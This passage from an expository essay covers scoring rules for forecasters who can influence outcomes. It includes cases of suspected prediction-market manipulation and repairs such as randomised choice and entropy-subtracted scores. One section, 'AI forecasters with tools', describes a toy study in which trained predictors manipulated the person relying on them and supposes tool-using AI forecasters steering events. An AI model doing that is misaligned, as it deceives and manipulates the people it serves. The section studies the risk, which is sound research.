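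*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses a small market in which the traders decide the result. Alice and Bob each receive a private signal of 0 or 1. Alice trades first, from a starting price of ½, and Bob then chooses whether to trade. Afterwards both vote 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. Chakraborty and Das assume that Bob votes according to his signal if he hasn't traded.

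If Alice raises the price above ½, she does best to vote 1, whatever her signal. Bob can then profit by raising the price to 1 and voting 1, or by returning it to ½ and voting 0. If the price is p and the market uses the Brier score, the first earns him (1 − p)² and the second earns him (p − ½)². These are equal at p = 0.75, and above that price Bob would vote against her. So if Alice expects him to trade, she stops at 0.75 and leaves him enough profit to cooperate. She earns 0.1875 and he earns 0.0625.

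The final price in this case is 1, a perfect forecast of the result. But Bob ignored his signal when he voted, and Alice's price shows only which signal she thought he was more likely to have. If Bob is very likely to stay away, Alice does better by predicting his honest vote, and her price is then informative. When she thinks there is a 25% chance that his signal is 0, this happens only if he is more than about 95% likely to stay away.

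Chakraborty and Das chose two traders with equal power as a near-worst case. They exclude large elections, where each voter has very little influence, and their model fits a committee vote or a product launch better.

### Words, thermometers and closing prices

People have already decided the outcomes of real bets, sometimes with very little effort. On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended the company's quarterly earnings call by reading out the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), the words were part of an $84,000 market on Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket, where users bet on what people would say during the call. A speaker controls all his own words, so he can make a whole set of these bets pay at once, and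 the price of any combination depends on what he decides to do.

A bet on the weather depends on a measurement, which seems easier to influence than the weather itself. In April 2026 Polymarket settled its bets on the highest daily temperature in Paris with readings from a station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the readings jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April. On the evening of 15 April, they rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, while humidity fell sharply. Each jump set that day's highest reading. The two markets attracted about $1.4 million in bets in total, and each had more than twice the usual volume.

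Fanatik's *Schema incredibilă prin care a măsluit un pariu pe meteo*, citing the Financial Times, reports winnings of $13,990 on a stake of less than $30 for the first day and $21,000 on a stake of $119 for the second. Such large returns were possible only because the market odds implied that these temperatures were very unlikely, which is consistent with the divergence formula.

France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that weather enthusiasts suspected a battery-powered hairdryer, but the cause was still unconfirmed. The winning bets alone don't show who, if anyone, interfered with the sensor. On 19 April Polymarket switched to another airport's readings. False readings could harm people who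 had never placed a bet, because the airport uses the station's data for safety and insurers use them to decide when to pay claims.

The best statistical evidence concerns Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher after five minutes than at the start. Someone who holds the contract can buy or sell Bitcoin just before the end to push the price above or below its starting level. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, examined trading on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange whose price closely tracks the one that settles the contract. After the contract's launch in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling in the final ten seconds rose by about 50%. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was priced near even, where a small price change is most likely to change the result. About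 a quarter of the price movement in these close cases reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that much of the trading didn't reflect new information.

They classified the tenth of periods with the most unusual final-second trading as manipulated. In those periods, a side that the contract gave a 90% to 100% chance shortly before the end lost 34% of the time if the late trading went against it, compared with 1% in normal periods. These trades are hard to explain as dealers innocently trading Bitcoin to offset the risk of contracts they had sold, because dealers have little risk left to offset when the result is almost certain, and they would normally build up such positions gradually rather than in a single burst.

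Dai and colleagues also identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and broke even in the others. They selected these accounts by their profits, so some may belong to lucky traders. The profits are large partly because of this selection, and they don't prove intent. The trading pattern is stronger evidence because Dai and colleagues classified the periods without using the contract's price or result.

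A rule change gave them a further test. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and from 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. The suspicious pattern largely disappeared, and late trading against the favoured side no longer made that side lose more often than usual. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some of that fall is expected because the accounts were selected as past winners, but luck doesn't explain why the trading pattern largely disappeared too. A longer contract also seems to help. At the end of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, the imbalance rose by only about 7%, and Dai and colleagues found no detectable effect on the price.

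These repairs make the outcome harder to change without altering the scoring formula. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that Kalshi will also use data from The Weather Company to verify the outcomes of some of its weather markets. Trading in its climate and weather markets has grown by 500% in a year and is on course for $1.1 billion annually. But better measurement can't stop a trader from causing the outcome she bet on. Paddison (2026), in *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets*, describes markets on wildfires, which experts warn could lead to disaster. A trader could start a fire herself, and accurate data would then settle the bet in her favor.

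### AI forecasters with tools

An AI system that makes forecasts may also be able to send messages, place trades or run software. If its developers train it to minimise a penalty on events it can affect, the formulas above apply to it too. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it would learn to influence those events to reduce its penalty.

In a toy environment described in Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules*, trained predictors learned to manipulate the person who relied on their predictions. A predictor trained for accuracy can score better by steering that person towards actions with more predictable results. These predictors did so through their forecasts, not by using tools to change the events. The experiment shows that training can produce a preference for predictable outcomes in a simple setting, but not how often a forecaster with tools would interfere with what it predicts.

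Other misconduct by AI agents can't settle this question either. An agent might break a rule to finish a task or because it misunderstood an instruction, and neither would show that it wanted an event to be easier to predict.

Researchers could test this directly by giving two copies of the same forecaster the same tools in a simulated world. They would train one copy on a joint score and the other on separate scores for each event, then compare the outcomes with those that occur when neither copy can act. If the first copy strengthened the links between events and the second didn't, the joint score would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to examine the outcomes as well as the forecasts, since both copies might report every probability accurately.

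## Forecasts that guide a decision

Most forecasters can't directly change the outcomes they predict, but many advise someone who can. For example, a manager asks what would happen under each of several options and picks one based on the answers. He then sees the outcome of that option but never learns what the others would have led to.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. An expert fills in a table of probabilities, with one row for each action and one column for each outcome. The company applies a *decision rule*, which uses the table to choose an action or to assign a probability to each action. The company sees an outcome only for the action it takes, so only one row can be compared with what happened, and the expert's entries help determine which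 row that is.

Using a forecast to choose an action makes scoring difficult only when the action changes the outcome being scored. The solar manager in the opening example decides which plants to run, but her decision doesn't affect the weather. If she measures the sunshine at all three plants, an ordinary joint score works whichever ones she runs.

### Steering the choice

Suppose a manager can run one of two projects. The first succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. He runs the project with the higher forecast and gives the forecaster a Brier penalty for that project alone. If she is honest, he runs the first project and she expects a penalty of 0.25. If she says 0.2 for the first and 0.25 for the second, he runs the second, and her expected penalty is

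0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19.

Boeken and colleagues adapted this example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, who first pointed out the problem. The forecaster prefers predictable outcomes, like the engineer with the traffic lights, but she can act on that preference through her forecasts alone. Her record looks perfect because her forecast for the second project is exactly right and nobody tests her false forecast for the first. But the manager's projects succeed half as often as they could.

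The same weakness affects *decision markets*, which Hanson proposed in 1999. The sponsor opens one prediction market for each action, takes the action with the best market forecast, settles that market and cancels the others. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and cancels the solar market, so she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she expects to gain 2/9 under a quadratic score. The company then has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

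A trader steers the decision towards the action for which the market's forecast is most wrong, whereas a lone forecaster steers it towards the action whose outcome is easiest to predict.

### Forecasts conditional on the action

A *conditional forecast* gives a separate distribution for each action, as the expert's table does. Climate scientists publish such forecasts when they predict global temperatures for several scenarios of future pollution. A public forecast may have no fixed point, and conditioning can solve this problem.

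Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with Covid-19. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above one half. Suppose also, for simplicity, that many cases occur exactly when there is no distancing. No single forecast can then be true, as with the road that every driver avoids once a jam looks likely. If the forecaster instead gives the probability of many cases as 1 without distancing and 0 with it, both forecasts are true and stay true once published. The officials compare them, order distancing and see few cases, as predicted.

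The conditional forecast works here because the target is *forecast-invariant*, meaning the distribution of the outcome given the action is the same whatever the forecaster says. In their first theorem, Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast exists in every world that fits a diagram of causes and effects if and only if the diagram leaves no connection between forecast and outcome once the action is known.

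For the first half of the proof, if the target is forecast-invariant, its distribution is the same whatever the forecaster announces, so that distribution is the correct forecast. For the other half, suppose some path runs from the forecast to the outcome without passing through the action. The same diagram then also fits a world where outcomes follow a distribution P₀ if the forecaster announces P₁ for any action, and follow P₁ if she doesn't, so no forecast she announces can be correct.

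Such direct paths are common. People may stay at home because they read the forecast, before officials decide anything, and the forecaster would then have to condition on their behaviour as well. A hidden common cause also breaks the condition. Suppose officials see hospital figures that the forecaster can't, and these figures help predict the wave. An alarming forecast makes officials order distancing even when the hospitals are quiet. The forecast therefore changes which waves officials respond to with distancing, even if it influences only the officials.

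The theorem doesn't rule out correct forecasts in a particular world with a direct path. The smooth response functions in earlier sections all had fixed points, but a forecaster who knows only the diagram can't assume that one exists. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid-19 in Germany and Poland that avoided the problem differently, by forecasting only over periods too short for new health measures to matter much.

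### Why an ordinary score still fails

In the example with two projects, the target is already forecast-invariant, since each project's chance of success is fixed. A correct forecast exists, but the Brier score still rewards a false one. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast *observationally correct* if it is right for every action that may be taken after it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right for the actions that won't be taken. The forecast of 0.2 and 0.25 was observationally correct but counterfactually wrong.

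Under other decision rules, even the forecast that the manager tests can be false. Suppose he prefers to run the first project, and switches to the second only if the forecast for the first is at most 0.4 and the forecast for the second is at least 0.4. The forecaster now does well by saying 0.4 for both. He switches, and she expects a penalty of

0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.4² = 0.21,

which is still below the 0.25 that she expects if she is honest. Her forecast for the project he runs is 0.15 too high.

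Boeken and colleagues' second theorem generalises this example. It applies to any scoring rule under which some false report about an easily predicted outcome has a lower expected penalty than an honest report about a harder one:

S(P₁, P₁) < S(F, P₁) < S(P₀, P₀).

Here P₁ is the easy distribution, P₀ is the hard one and F is the false report. The Brier, log and energy scores all meet this condition, because a small enough error on an easy outcome worsens the expected score by less than the difference in entropy. If the evaluator scores only the forecast for the chosen action, using a scoring rule that meets the condition, then by the theorem there are forecast-invariant worlds in which an observationally incorrect forecast scores better than the correct one. Such worlds exist both when the decision rule picks an action with certainty and when it always gives every action some chance.

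The proof uses a decision-maker who takes the easy action if the forecast for it is F and the hard one otherwise. Honest forecasts therefore always lead to the hard action. For the second kind of world, the proof mixes this rule with a fixed lottery over all the actions, which picks the easy action rarely enough that lying still has an advantage.

The decision rule in the proof is artificial, but the manager's reluctance to switch is reasonable. Making some of his decisions at random does not by itself remove the forecaster's incentive to misreport. If he tosses a coin to decide a third of the time and otherwise follows his rule, the honest forecaster expects a penalty of about 0.24, while the one who says 0.4 for both expects about 0.22.

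What the theorem excludes is a single ordinary rule that works for every way of choosing. An evaluator who knows how the manager chooses can use that knowledge in the score. (Boeken and colleagues also discuss subtracting an estimate of the outcome's own uncertainty, and making several forecasters compete.)

### Choosing at random and reweighting the score

The first repair is to give every action some chance and divide the penalty by the probability of the action taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, introduced the method in 2011, and it is known as *inverse-probability weighting*. If the manager takes action a with probability R(a), the forecaster's expected penalty is

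Σ R(a) · S(p_a, q_a)/R(a) = Σ S(p_a, q_a),

where p_a is her forecast for action a and q_a is the true distribution. The probabilities cancel, so she faces the same incentives as if the manager took every action and scored every forecast. She can still influence his choice, but she no longer gains from doing so.

Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and making the less likely ones worth more.

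They also prove that a decision market can't do without the randomness. Take two experts whose beliefs differ only about an action that the manager will never take after some forecast. Following that forecast, any report has the same expected penalty for both of them, so the same report is best for both, although their beliefs differ. For rules that do give every action a chance, they find all the scores that work. Restated as penalties, these have the form

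H(P) − ⟨h(P), P⟩ + h_{a,y}(P)/R(a),

where P is the whole table of forecasts, H is a strictly concave function of it, and h_{a,y} is the slope of H in the cell for action a and outcome y. This is the representation theorem again, with the probability of the action as a correction. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) derives such results from one general theorem about convex functions.

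The method also corrects the incentives in decision markets. In the energy example, the trader who corrects the solar forecast now expects to gain 2/9 whatever the company does. Claiming that wind has no chance lowers her expected gain by 0.32, which turns it into a loss. The company computes R from the final prices, so only the last trader can know what R will be, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes. Earlier traders don't need to know R, because it cancels out of their expected gains. The guarantee covers each trade on its own, so someone who plans to trade again may still profit by misleading the others first.

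The obvious drawback is that the manager must sometimes take an action he believes is bad. If he runs the project with the lower forecast a tenth of the time, his overall chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.475. He can make this loss almost zero by taking the bad action very rarely, but if he takes it with probability 0.01, the forecaster's penalty on those occasions is multiplied by 100. If he can't impose a penalty that large, he has to divide the whole score by 100, which also reduces the forecaster's reward for accuracy on an ordinary day to a hundredth of what it was.

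The manager also has to run the lottery he promised, even though, once he has read honest forecasts, he would rather skip it and take the best action. Chen and colleagues point out that he needn't fix the probabilities in advance, as long as the experts believe that every action could be chosen and that he will weight their scores accordingly. But experts who have watched him choose the best-looking action every time may stop believing this. And if someone else makes the decision, the evaluator may not know R at all. Boeken and colleagues write that it is unclear whether any estimate of the weights would preserve the guarantee.

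### Paying the forecaster by results

The second repair lets the manager always take the action that looks best. He gives the forecaster a stake in the result, so that she wants the same outcome he does. In the example with two projects, he could penalize her 1 if the project he runs fails and 0 if it succeeds. She then expects a penalty of 0.5 if he runs the first project and 0.75 if he runs the second, so she has no reason to talk him out of the first.

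Boeken and colleagues call this a *utility score*. They prove in their third theorem that it is proper if the target is forecast-invariant and the manager takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecast. It isn't strictly proper, because any forecast that leads to the right action gets the same score. For example, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 score the same as forecasts of 0.5 and 0.25.

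Their fourth theorem adds a small ordinary score to fix this for the chosen action. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, and the manager knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. He adds Δ times a strictly proper score that also lies between 0 and 1. If the forecaster steers him to a worse action, she loses more than Δ in expected utility and gains at most Δ from the added score. She therefore leads him to the best action, and the added score then makes the true forecast for that action her only best report.

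The table compares the methods on the two projects. For the reweighted score, the manager runs the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time. The last row adds 0.2 times the Brier score to the charge for failure.

| Expected penalty | Honest: 0.5 and 0.25 | Steering: 0.2 and 0.25 | First wrong: 0.7 and 0.25 | Second wrong: 0.5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, chosen project only | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.290 | 0.250 |
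| Reweighted Brier score | 0.438 | 0.528 | 0.478 | 0.460 |
| Charge for failure | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Charge plus 0.2 × Brier | 0.550 | 0.788 | 0.558 | 0.550 |

Only the reweighted score penalises the error about the project that the manager usually rejects. If he always takes the action that looks best, no score can penalise that error, because there is never an outcome to compare with the forecast for the rejected project.

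*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes every proper rule of this kind as a way of selling the expert shares in the manager's project. Each share pays 1 per unit of utility. Suppose the price starts at 0 and rises steadily, reaching 1 when the expert has bought one share. An expert who expects a utility of μ buys until the price reaches μ. She pays μ²/2 for μ shares, which she expects to pay out μ², so her expected profit is μ²/2. She therefore recommends the first project, because she expects to make 0.125 on it and only 0.031 on the second. The manager can tell from the quantity she buys that she expects a utility of 0.5 from the first project.

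With several experts, this approach gives up some of what makes prediction markets attractive. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, in general, no expert may hold a position that gains when the project goes badly, so nobody can sell shares short. The manager also cannot pay experts according to how much they change his mind. If two pieces of evidence lead an expert to expect the same utility, she must receive the same expected reward for either, even if only one of them changes the manager's plan. The only solution they see is to set each expert's stake beforehand, according to how valuable her information is likely to be.

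All these rules assume the expert has no other interest in the decision. An adviser whose own firm would build the wind farm may accept a worse score to get the contract. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes to compensate such an expert for what she loses when the manager takes an action she likes less, which makes her indifferent to the manager's choice again. Chen and colleagues note that this model assumes the action doesn't affect the predicted event.

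### When the outcome has several parts

A joint score gives the forecaster more reasons to steer the decision, because actions can differ in how they make the events depend on each other. The calculations in this part are new. Suppose the traffic office must choose between two signal plans and wants as few jams as possible. With separate controllers, each road jams independently on 48% of mornings. With a shared controller, both roads jam on half of all mornings and neither jams on the rest. The separate controllers are slightly better, averaging 0.96 jams per morning instead of 1.

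An honest forecaster's expected joint Brier penalty is 0.749 for the separate controllers and 0.500 for the shared one. If the office scores only the forecast for the plan it adopts, she minimizes her expected penalty by exaggerating the risk of jams under separate controllers enough that the office picks the shared one. Scoring each road separately would remove this incentive, because the expected Brier penalties for the roads sum to 0.499 under separate controllers and 0.500 under the shared one. However, separate scores wouldn't reveal the dependence between the roads.

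Inverse-probability weighting works the same way for joint forecasts. The office can divide any strictly proper joint score by the probability of the plan it used, and the forecaster then does best by reporting the true joint distribution under every plan. But evidence about rejected plans accumulates slowly. With the log score, an evaluator needed about 20 mornings to detect a forecast that ignored a correlation of 0.8. If the office uses a plan on one morning in a hundred, it needs about 2,000 mornings to observe that plan 20 times. Decisions with several parts take even longer to evaluate. Ten traffic lights with two settings each allow 1,024 plans, so an office that spreads a tenth of its mornings evenly over all of them tries each one about once in 10,000 mornings.

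When the expert is paid by results, a proper rule can elicit much less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly reward only the right recommendation, its expected utility, and a forecast of any evidence that the manager observes before acting. The reason is the same as with charges for harmful outcomes. If the rule's entropy depended on anything besides expected utility, the expert would recommend a slightly worse action with a more predictable outcome. The entropy can therefore depend only on expected utility, so the rule can't be strictly proper for a joint forecast.

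For a single project that succeeds or fails, this restriction costs nothing, because the expected utility determines the whole distribution. The manager can even add a Brier score without knowing the gap between the projects. If the true chance of success is q and the Brier score has weight w, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of

1 − q + w · q(1 − q),

which falls as q rises for any w up to 1. She always prefers the better project.

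In the traffic example, the restriction hides information that a joint forecast is meant to provide. If the office cares only about the average number of jams, a forecast that treats the roads as independent has the same expected utility as one with the right correlation, provided the marginals agree. If the office loses money only when both roads jam, the score reveals only the probability of that combination.

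The small added score can recover the rest if the office knows the gap between its plans. Suppose it charges the forecaster half a unit for each jam plus w times the joint Brier score, and the expected jam charges under the two plans are 0.48 and 0.50. The forecaster prefers the better plan only while w is below about 0.08. Boeken and colleagues' theorem, which must hold in the worst case, allows a weight of just under 0.01, because the joint Brier score can be as high as 2. At that weight, ignoring a correlation of 0.8 adds only 0.0016 per morning to the forecaster's expected total charge, so she may not bother to work out the correlation if doing so takes any effort.

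The action may not affect some parts of the outcome. The office can't change the overnight rain, for example, so it can score a forecast of the rain with any strictly proper rule and pay by results only for the jams that follow. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a manager with two experts who always follows the first one's recommendation and pays her by results. The second expert's forecast then can't change the choice, so the manager can give it an ordinary score. The traffic office could give the second expert a joint score for a forecast under the adopted plan. That forecast comes too late to help choose the plan, but the office can still use it to decide how many tow trucks to keep ready.

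## Subtracting the outcome's own uncertainty from the score

A forecaster who can influence an outcome gains by making it more predictable, because her expected penalty includes the outcome's entropy. Boeken and colleagues propose subtracting that entropy, so that her expected penalty is only the gap between her forecast and the distribution it brings about. For a single public forecast p, this gap is D(p, f(p)), which they call the *performative divergence*.

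In the earlier example with f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p, the forecaster did best under the Brier score to report 0.8 instead of the fixed point 0.6. If she pays the divergence alone, her expected penalty is

(p − 0.36 − 0.4p)² = 0.36(p − 0.6)²,

which is zero at 0.6 and positive everywhere else.

Chan's audits also penalize a divergence, but they measure it from the probability the event would have had without the forecast. In his election example, the announcement of 0.9 that passed the audit has a performative divergence of (0.9 − 0.644)² = 0.066. This divergence is zero only if the forecaster announces 0.777, because the candidate's chance is then also 0.777.

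When forecasts are conditional on an action, the performative divergence is

Σ R(a) · D(p_a, q_a),

where R(a) is the probability of action a after the forecast, p_a is the forecast for that action and q_a is the true distribution under it. Boeken and colleagues' fifth theorem assumes that some forecast is right for every action that may follow it. If the underlying score is strictly proper, such forecasts are then the only ones with the lowest performative divergence.

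Divergences are never negative, so their weighted average isn't either. A forecast that is right for every action that may follow it has an average of zero. Any other forecast is wrong about some action that may follow it, so its average is positive. The forecaster's report can still change the weights and the true distributions, but it can't push the average below zero.

Unlike inverse-probability weighting, this method doesn't require the manager to choose at random or the evaluator to know R. It also works when people react to the forecast directly, if a correct forecast exists. When the manager was reluctant to switch projects, the forecaster gained under the Brier score by reporting 0.4 for both. That report has a performative divergence of 0.15² = 0.0225, while an honest report has a divergence of 0.

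### Why the evaluator needs two outcomes

The evaluator doesn't know f(p), so she has to use observed outcomes to estimate the divergence. A single outcome is not enough, because for any fixed report p, the average of a penalty computed from one outcome is linear in the true probability q, while (p − q)² is quadratic in q.

*Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) studies scores that use several outcomes at once. One example is the variance, which no score based on one outcome can elicit. The reason is the same as for copulas: a certain event and an impossible one both have zero variance, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of ¼. But with two independent outcomes, ½(y₁ − y₂)² equals the variance on average.

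For a yes-or-no event the variance is q(1 − q), which is also the Brier entropy. The evaluator can therefore take the average Brier penalty over two outcomes and subtract ½(y₁ − y₂)². The result simplifies to

(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

If the outcomes are independent and each has probability q, the average of this product is (p − q)². A report of 0.8, which makes the true probability 0.68, leads to three possible penalties:

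| How often the event happens | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both times | 0.4624 | 0.04 |
| Once | 0.4352 | −0.16 |
| Neither time | 0.1024 | 0.64 |

The average is 0.0144, exactly (0.8 − 0.68)². If the forecaster reports 0.6, the penalties are 0.16, −0.24 and 0.36, and they average zero.

For n outcomes, of which a fraction p̂ are "yes", Boeken and colleagues use

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

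Chance variation in p̂ adds q(1 − q)/n to the average of the first term, and the second term removes exactly that amount. If there are several actions, the evaluator applies the formula to each and weights each result by how often that action occurred.

An unbiased estimate of the divergence is enough because the forecaster minimises her expected penalty, and the estimate's expected value is the divergence. According to *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026), this holds for any sample size at which the formula is defined, however much the estimate varies.

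Some penalties have to be negative, because an honest forecaster's penalties must average zero. An evaluator who replaces the negative ones with zero will undermine the incentive to report honestly. In the example, the expected penalty would then be 0.115 for the honest report of 0.6 but only 0.058 for claiming that the event is certain.

The variance matters to a forecaster who dislikes risk. With two outcomes, the standard deviation of an honest forecaster's penalty is q(1 − q), the entropy that the evaluator subtracted from the average, so a risk-averse forecaster may still prefer predictable outcomes. Using more outcomes weakens this preference. At the honest report of 0.6, the standard deviation falls from 0.24 with two outcomes to 0.036 with ten.

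### Biased estimates and the synthetic experiments

A simpler estimate of the divergence is (p̂ − p)² without the correction. Its average is the divergence plus q(1 − q)/n, so one nth of the entropy remains in the penalty, and the forecaster still gains a little by exaggerating:

| Outcomes for each forecast | 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report without the correction | 0.800 | 0.671 | 0.612 | 0.602 |
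| Best report with the correction | undefined | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Boeken and colleagues compared the two estimates, along with an inverse-probability score whose weights they estimated from the same data, on synthetic data from the example of the reluctant manager who tosses a coin a third of the time. One forecaster reports the true chances of success, 0.5 and 0.25, and another reports 0.7 and 0.45. For sample sizes from 2 to 46, they simulated 10,000 datasets per forecast, although they later mention 400 repetitions.

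They found that the corrected estimate was unbiased, while the other two were biased in small samples and became accurate in larger ones. The averages below follow from their formulas:

| Estimate and forecast | 2 outcomes | 10 outcomes | 46 outcomes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected divergence, correct forecast | 0.150 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Uncorrected divergence, wrong forecast | 0.190 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
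| Inverse-probability score, correct forecast | 0.300 | 0.407 | 0.437 | 0.438 |
| Inverse-probability score, wrong forecast | 0.351 | 0.481 | 0.517 | 0.518 |

The inverse-probability score comes out too low because small samples often contain no outcome for the second project, so its penalty is missing. With two outcomes, this happens 69% of the time.

The experiment tests the formulas but not the incentive. Both forecasts lead the manager to the same choice, so neither forecaster gains from influencing him, and even the biased estimates rank the correct forecast first on average. Boeken and colleagues also plotted medians, but unbiasedness is a property of the mean, so the proof is better evidence than the plots. In the two-outcome example with a report of 0.8, the median penalty is 0.04 and the mean is 0.0144.

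The corrected formula also divides by zero when an action occurs exactly once. With ten outcomes, this happens for the second project in about a third of datasets, and Boeken and colleagues don't say how they handled it. An evaluator can leave out any action that occurred only once. The remaining terms still average to squared errors with positive weights, so no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one.

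### Subtracting the entropy of a joint outcome

Boeken and colleagues also give an unbiased estimate for the energy score, which extends the method to joint forecasts. For each observed vector y_i, the penalty is

E‖X − y_i‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖ − (1/(2(n − 1))) Σ ‖y_i − y_j‖,

where the sum runs over the other outcomes that followed the same forecast and action, and n counts all the outcomes in that group. The evaluator then averages over i. The first two terms are the ordinary energy score. The third is half the average distance from this outcome to the others, which estimates the entropy.

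The third term leaves out the distance from an outcome to itself, just as the fair score leaves out the distance from a scenario to itself. If the forecast is a small ensemble, the evaluator needs both corrections.

A new calculation for the two roads shows how this works for dependence. As before, the true correlation between jams is 0.80, and publishing a forecast moves each joint probability a tenth of the way towards its stated value. Stating a correlation of 0.90 instead of 0.80 lowers the forecaster's expected energy score from 0.3799 to 0.3793. After the evaluator subtracts the entropy, the expected penalty is zero for the honest report and 0.0006 for the exaggerated one.

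To see where this figure comes from, suppose that both roads jam on the first of two mornings and neither does on the second. The exaggerating forecaster has an energy penalty of 0.354 on each morning. The two outcomes are √2 apart, so the evaluator subtracts half that distance, 0.707, which leaves −0.353. If both roads jam on both mornings, there is nothing to subtract and the penalty stays at 0.354. The average over all possible pairs of mornings is 0.0006. The score therefore detects the exaggerated correlation, although both marginals are right.

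The joint Brier score is even easier to correct. Its entropy, 1 − Σq_k², is the probability that two independent outcomes differ, so the evaluator averages the penalties for two mornings and subtracts 1 if their outcomes differed. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues use the same fact to elicit the single number Σq_k² using two outcomes. They show that no score using one outcome at a time can do this without in effect eliciting the whole distribution.

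No such correction exists for the log score. The expected value of any quantity computed from n independent outcomes is a polynomial in the true probabilities, of degree at most n. The log score's entropy, −Σ q_k ln q_k, isn't a polynomial, so every estimate from a fixed number of outcomes is biased for some distributions.

### What counts as a repeated outcome

The outcomes must be independent and from the same distribution, under the same forecast and the same action. A hospital might get such outcomes if it gives one forecast to many similar patients, and Casalaina-Martin and colleagues mention repeated scientific experiments. An election or a run on a particular bank has only one outcome. Publishing the same forecast again next year may not help, because people who saw what followed the first one may react differently.

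A forecaster could exploit the score if the evaluator uses similar events as substitutes, as Casalaina-Martin and colleagues do with nearby data points when they fit a model of the variance. If two events have probabilities q₁ and q₂ and she gives both the forecast p, her expected penalty is (p − q₁)(p − q₂). For example, if two patients have risks of 0.9 and 0.3 and she says 0.6 for both, she expects a penalty of −0.09, which is lower than the zero she would expect from stating each risk correctly. To prevent this, the evaluator has to pair cases that the forecaster can't tell apart.

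The parts of one joint outcome don't count as repeats either. Each of the two roads has an even chance of a jam, but their covariance is 0.20. If the evaluator treats the roads on a single morning as two outcomes, the average penalty for a report of p is

(p − ½)² + 0.20.

If her forecast has no influence, the forecaster can't change the covariance of 0.20 by choosing p. But an engineer who arranges for exactly one road to jam every morning changes the covariance to −0.25 and lowers her expected penalty by 0.45. The same problem arises with two mornings in the same storm. A forecast for a thousand roads on one morning still has only one joint outcome.

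### Whether a correct forecast exists, and which one she chooses

Boeken gives an example in which no single forecast is correct. Officials intervene if the forecast probability of an event is above 0.5. The event's true probability is 0.25 if they intervene and 0.8 if they don't. A forecast of 0.5 leads to no intervention, so its divergence is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. A forecast just above 0.5 leads to intervention, so its divergence is just over (0.5 − 0.25)² = 0.0625. The forecaster therefore does best to announce slightly more than 0.5, although the true probability is then 0.25. If she instead gives a separate probability for each action, she can report 0.25 and 0.8 and expect a penalty of zero.

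When several correct forecasts exist, the forecaster has no reason to prefer one over another. In the bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the fixed points 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all have zero divergence, so she may still announce 0.9 and make a run likely. Perdomo constructs a case where a perfectly calibrated predictor has the largest expected squared error of any available predictor.

A small charge for the bad outcome can break the tie. Suppose the forecaster pays the performative divergence plus 0.01 if the bank suffers a run. By a new calculation, her best report is then about 0.095, which makes the true probability 0.098. The newspaper has to know which outcome is bad, and the forecast is no longer exactly honest, but the error is only 0.3 percentage points. (A run on one bank wouldn't provide the repeated outcomes needed to estimate the divergence, so the example only illustrates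 the size of the error.)

When a forecast guides a decision, the forecaster is also indifferent to which action the manager takes. In the first example with two projects, the report of 0.2 and 0.25 that steers the manager to the worse project now has an expected penalty of zero, the same as an honest report.

The manager can fix this by adding a charge for failure, as with payment by results. If he always takes the action that looks best and the forecast doesn't otherwise affect the outcomes, an honest report minimises both the expected charge and the divergence. Any positive weight on the divergence then works, even if he doesn't know how far apart the projects are. This combination isn't in Boeken and colleagues' paper, but the result follows from their third and fifth theorems.

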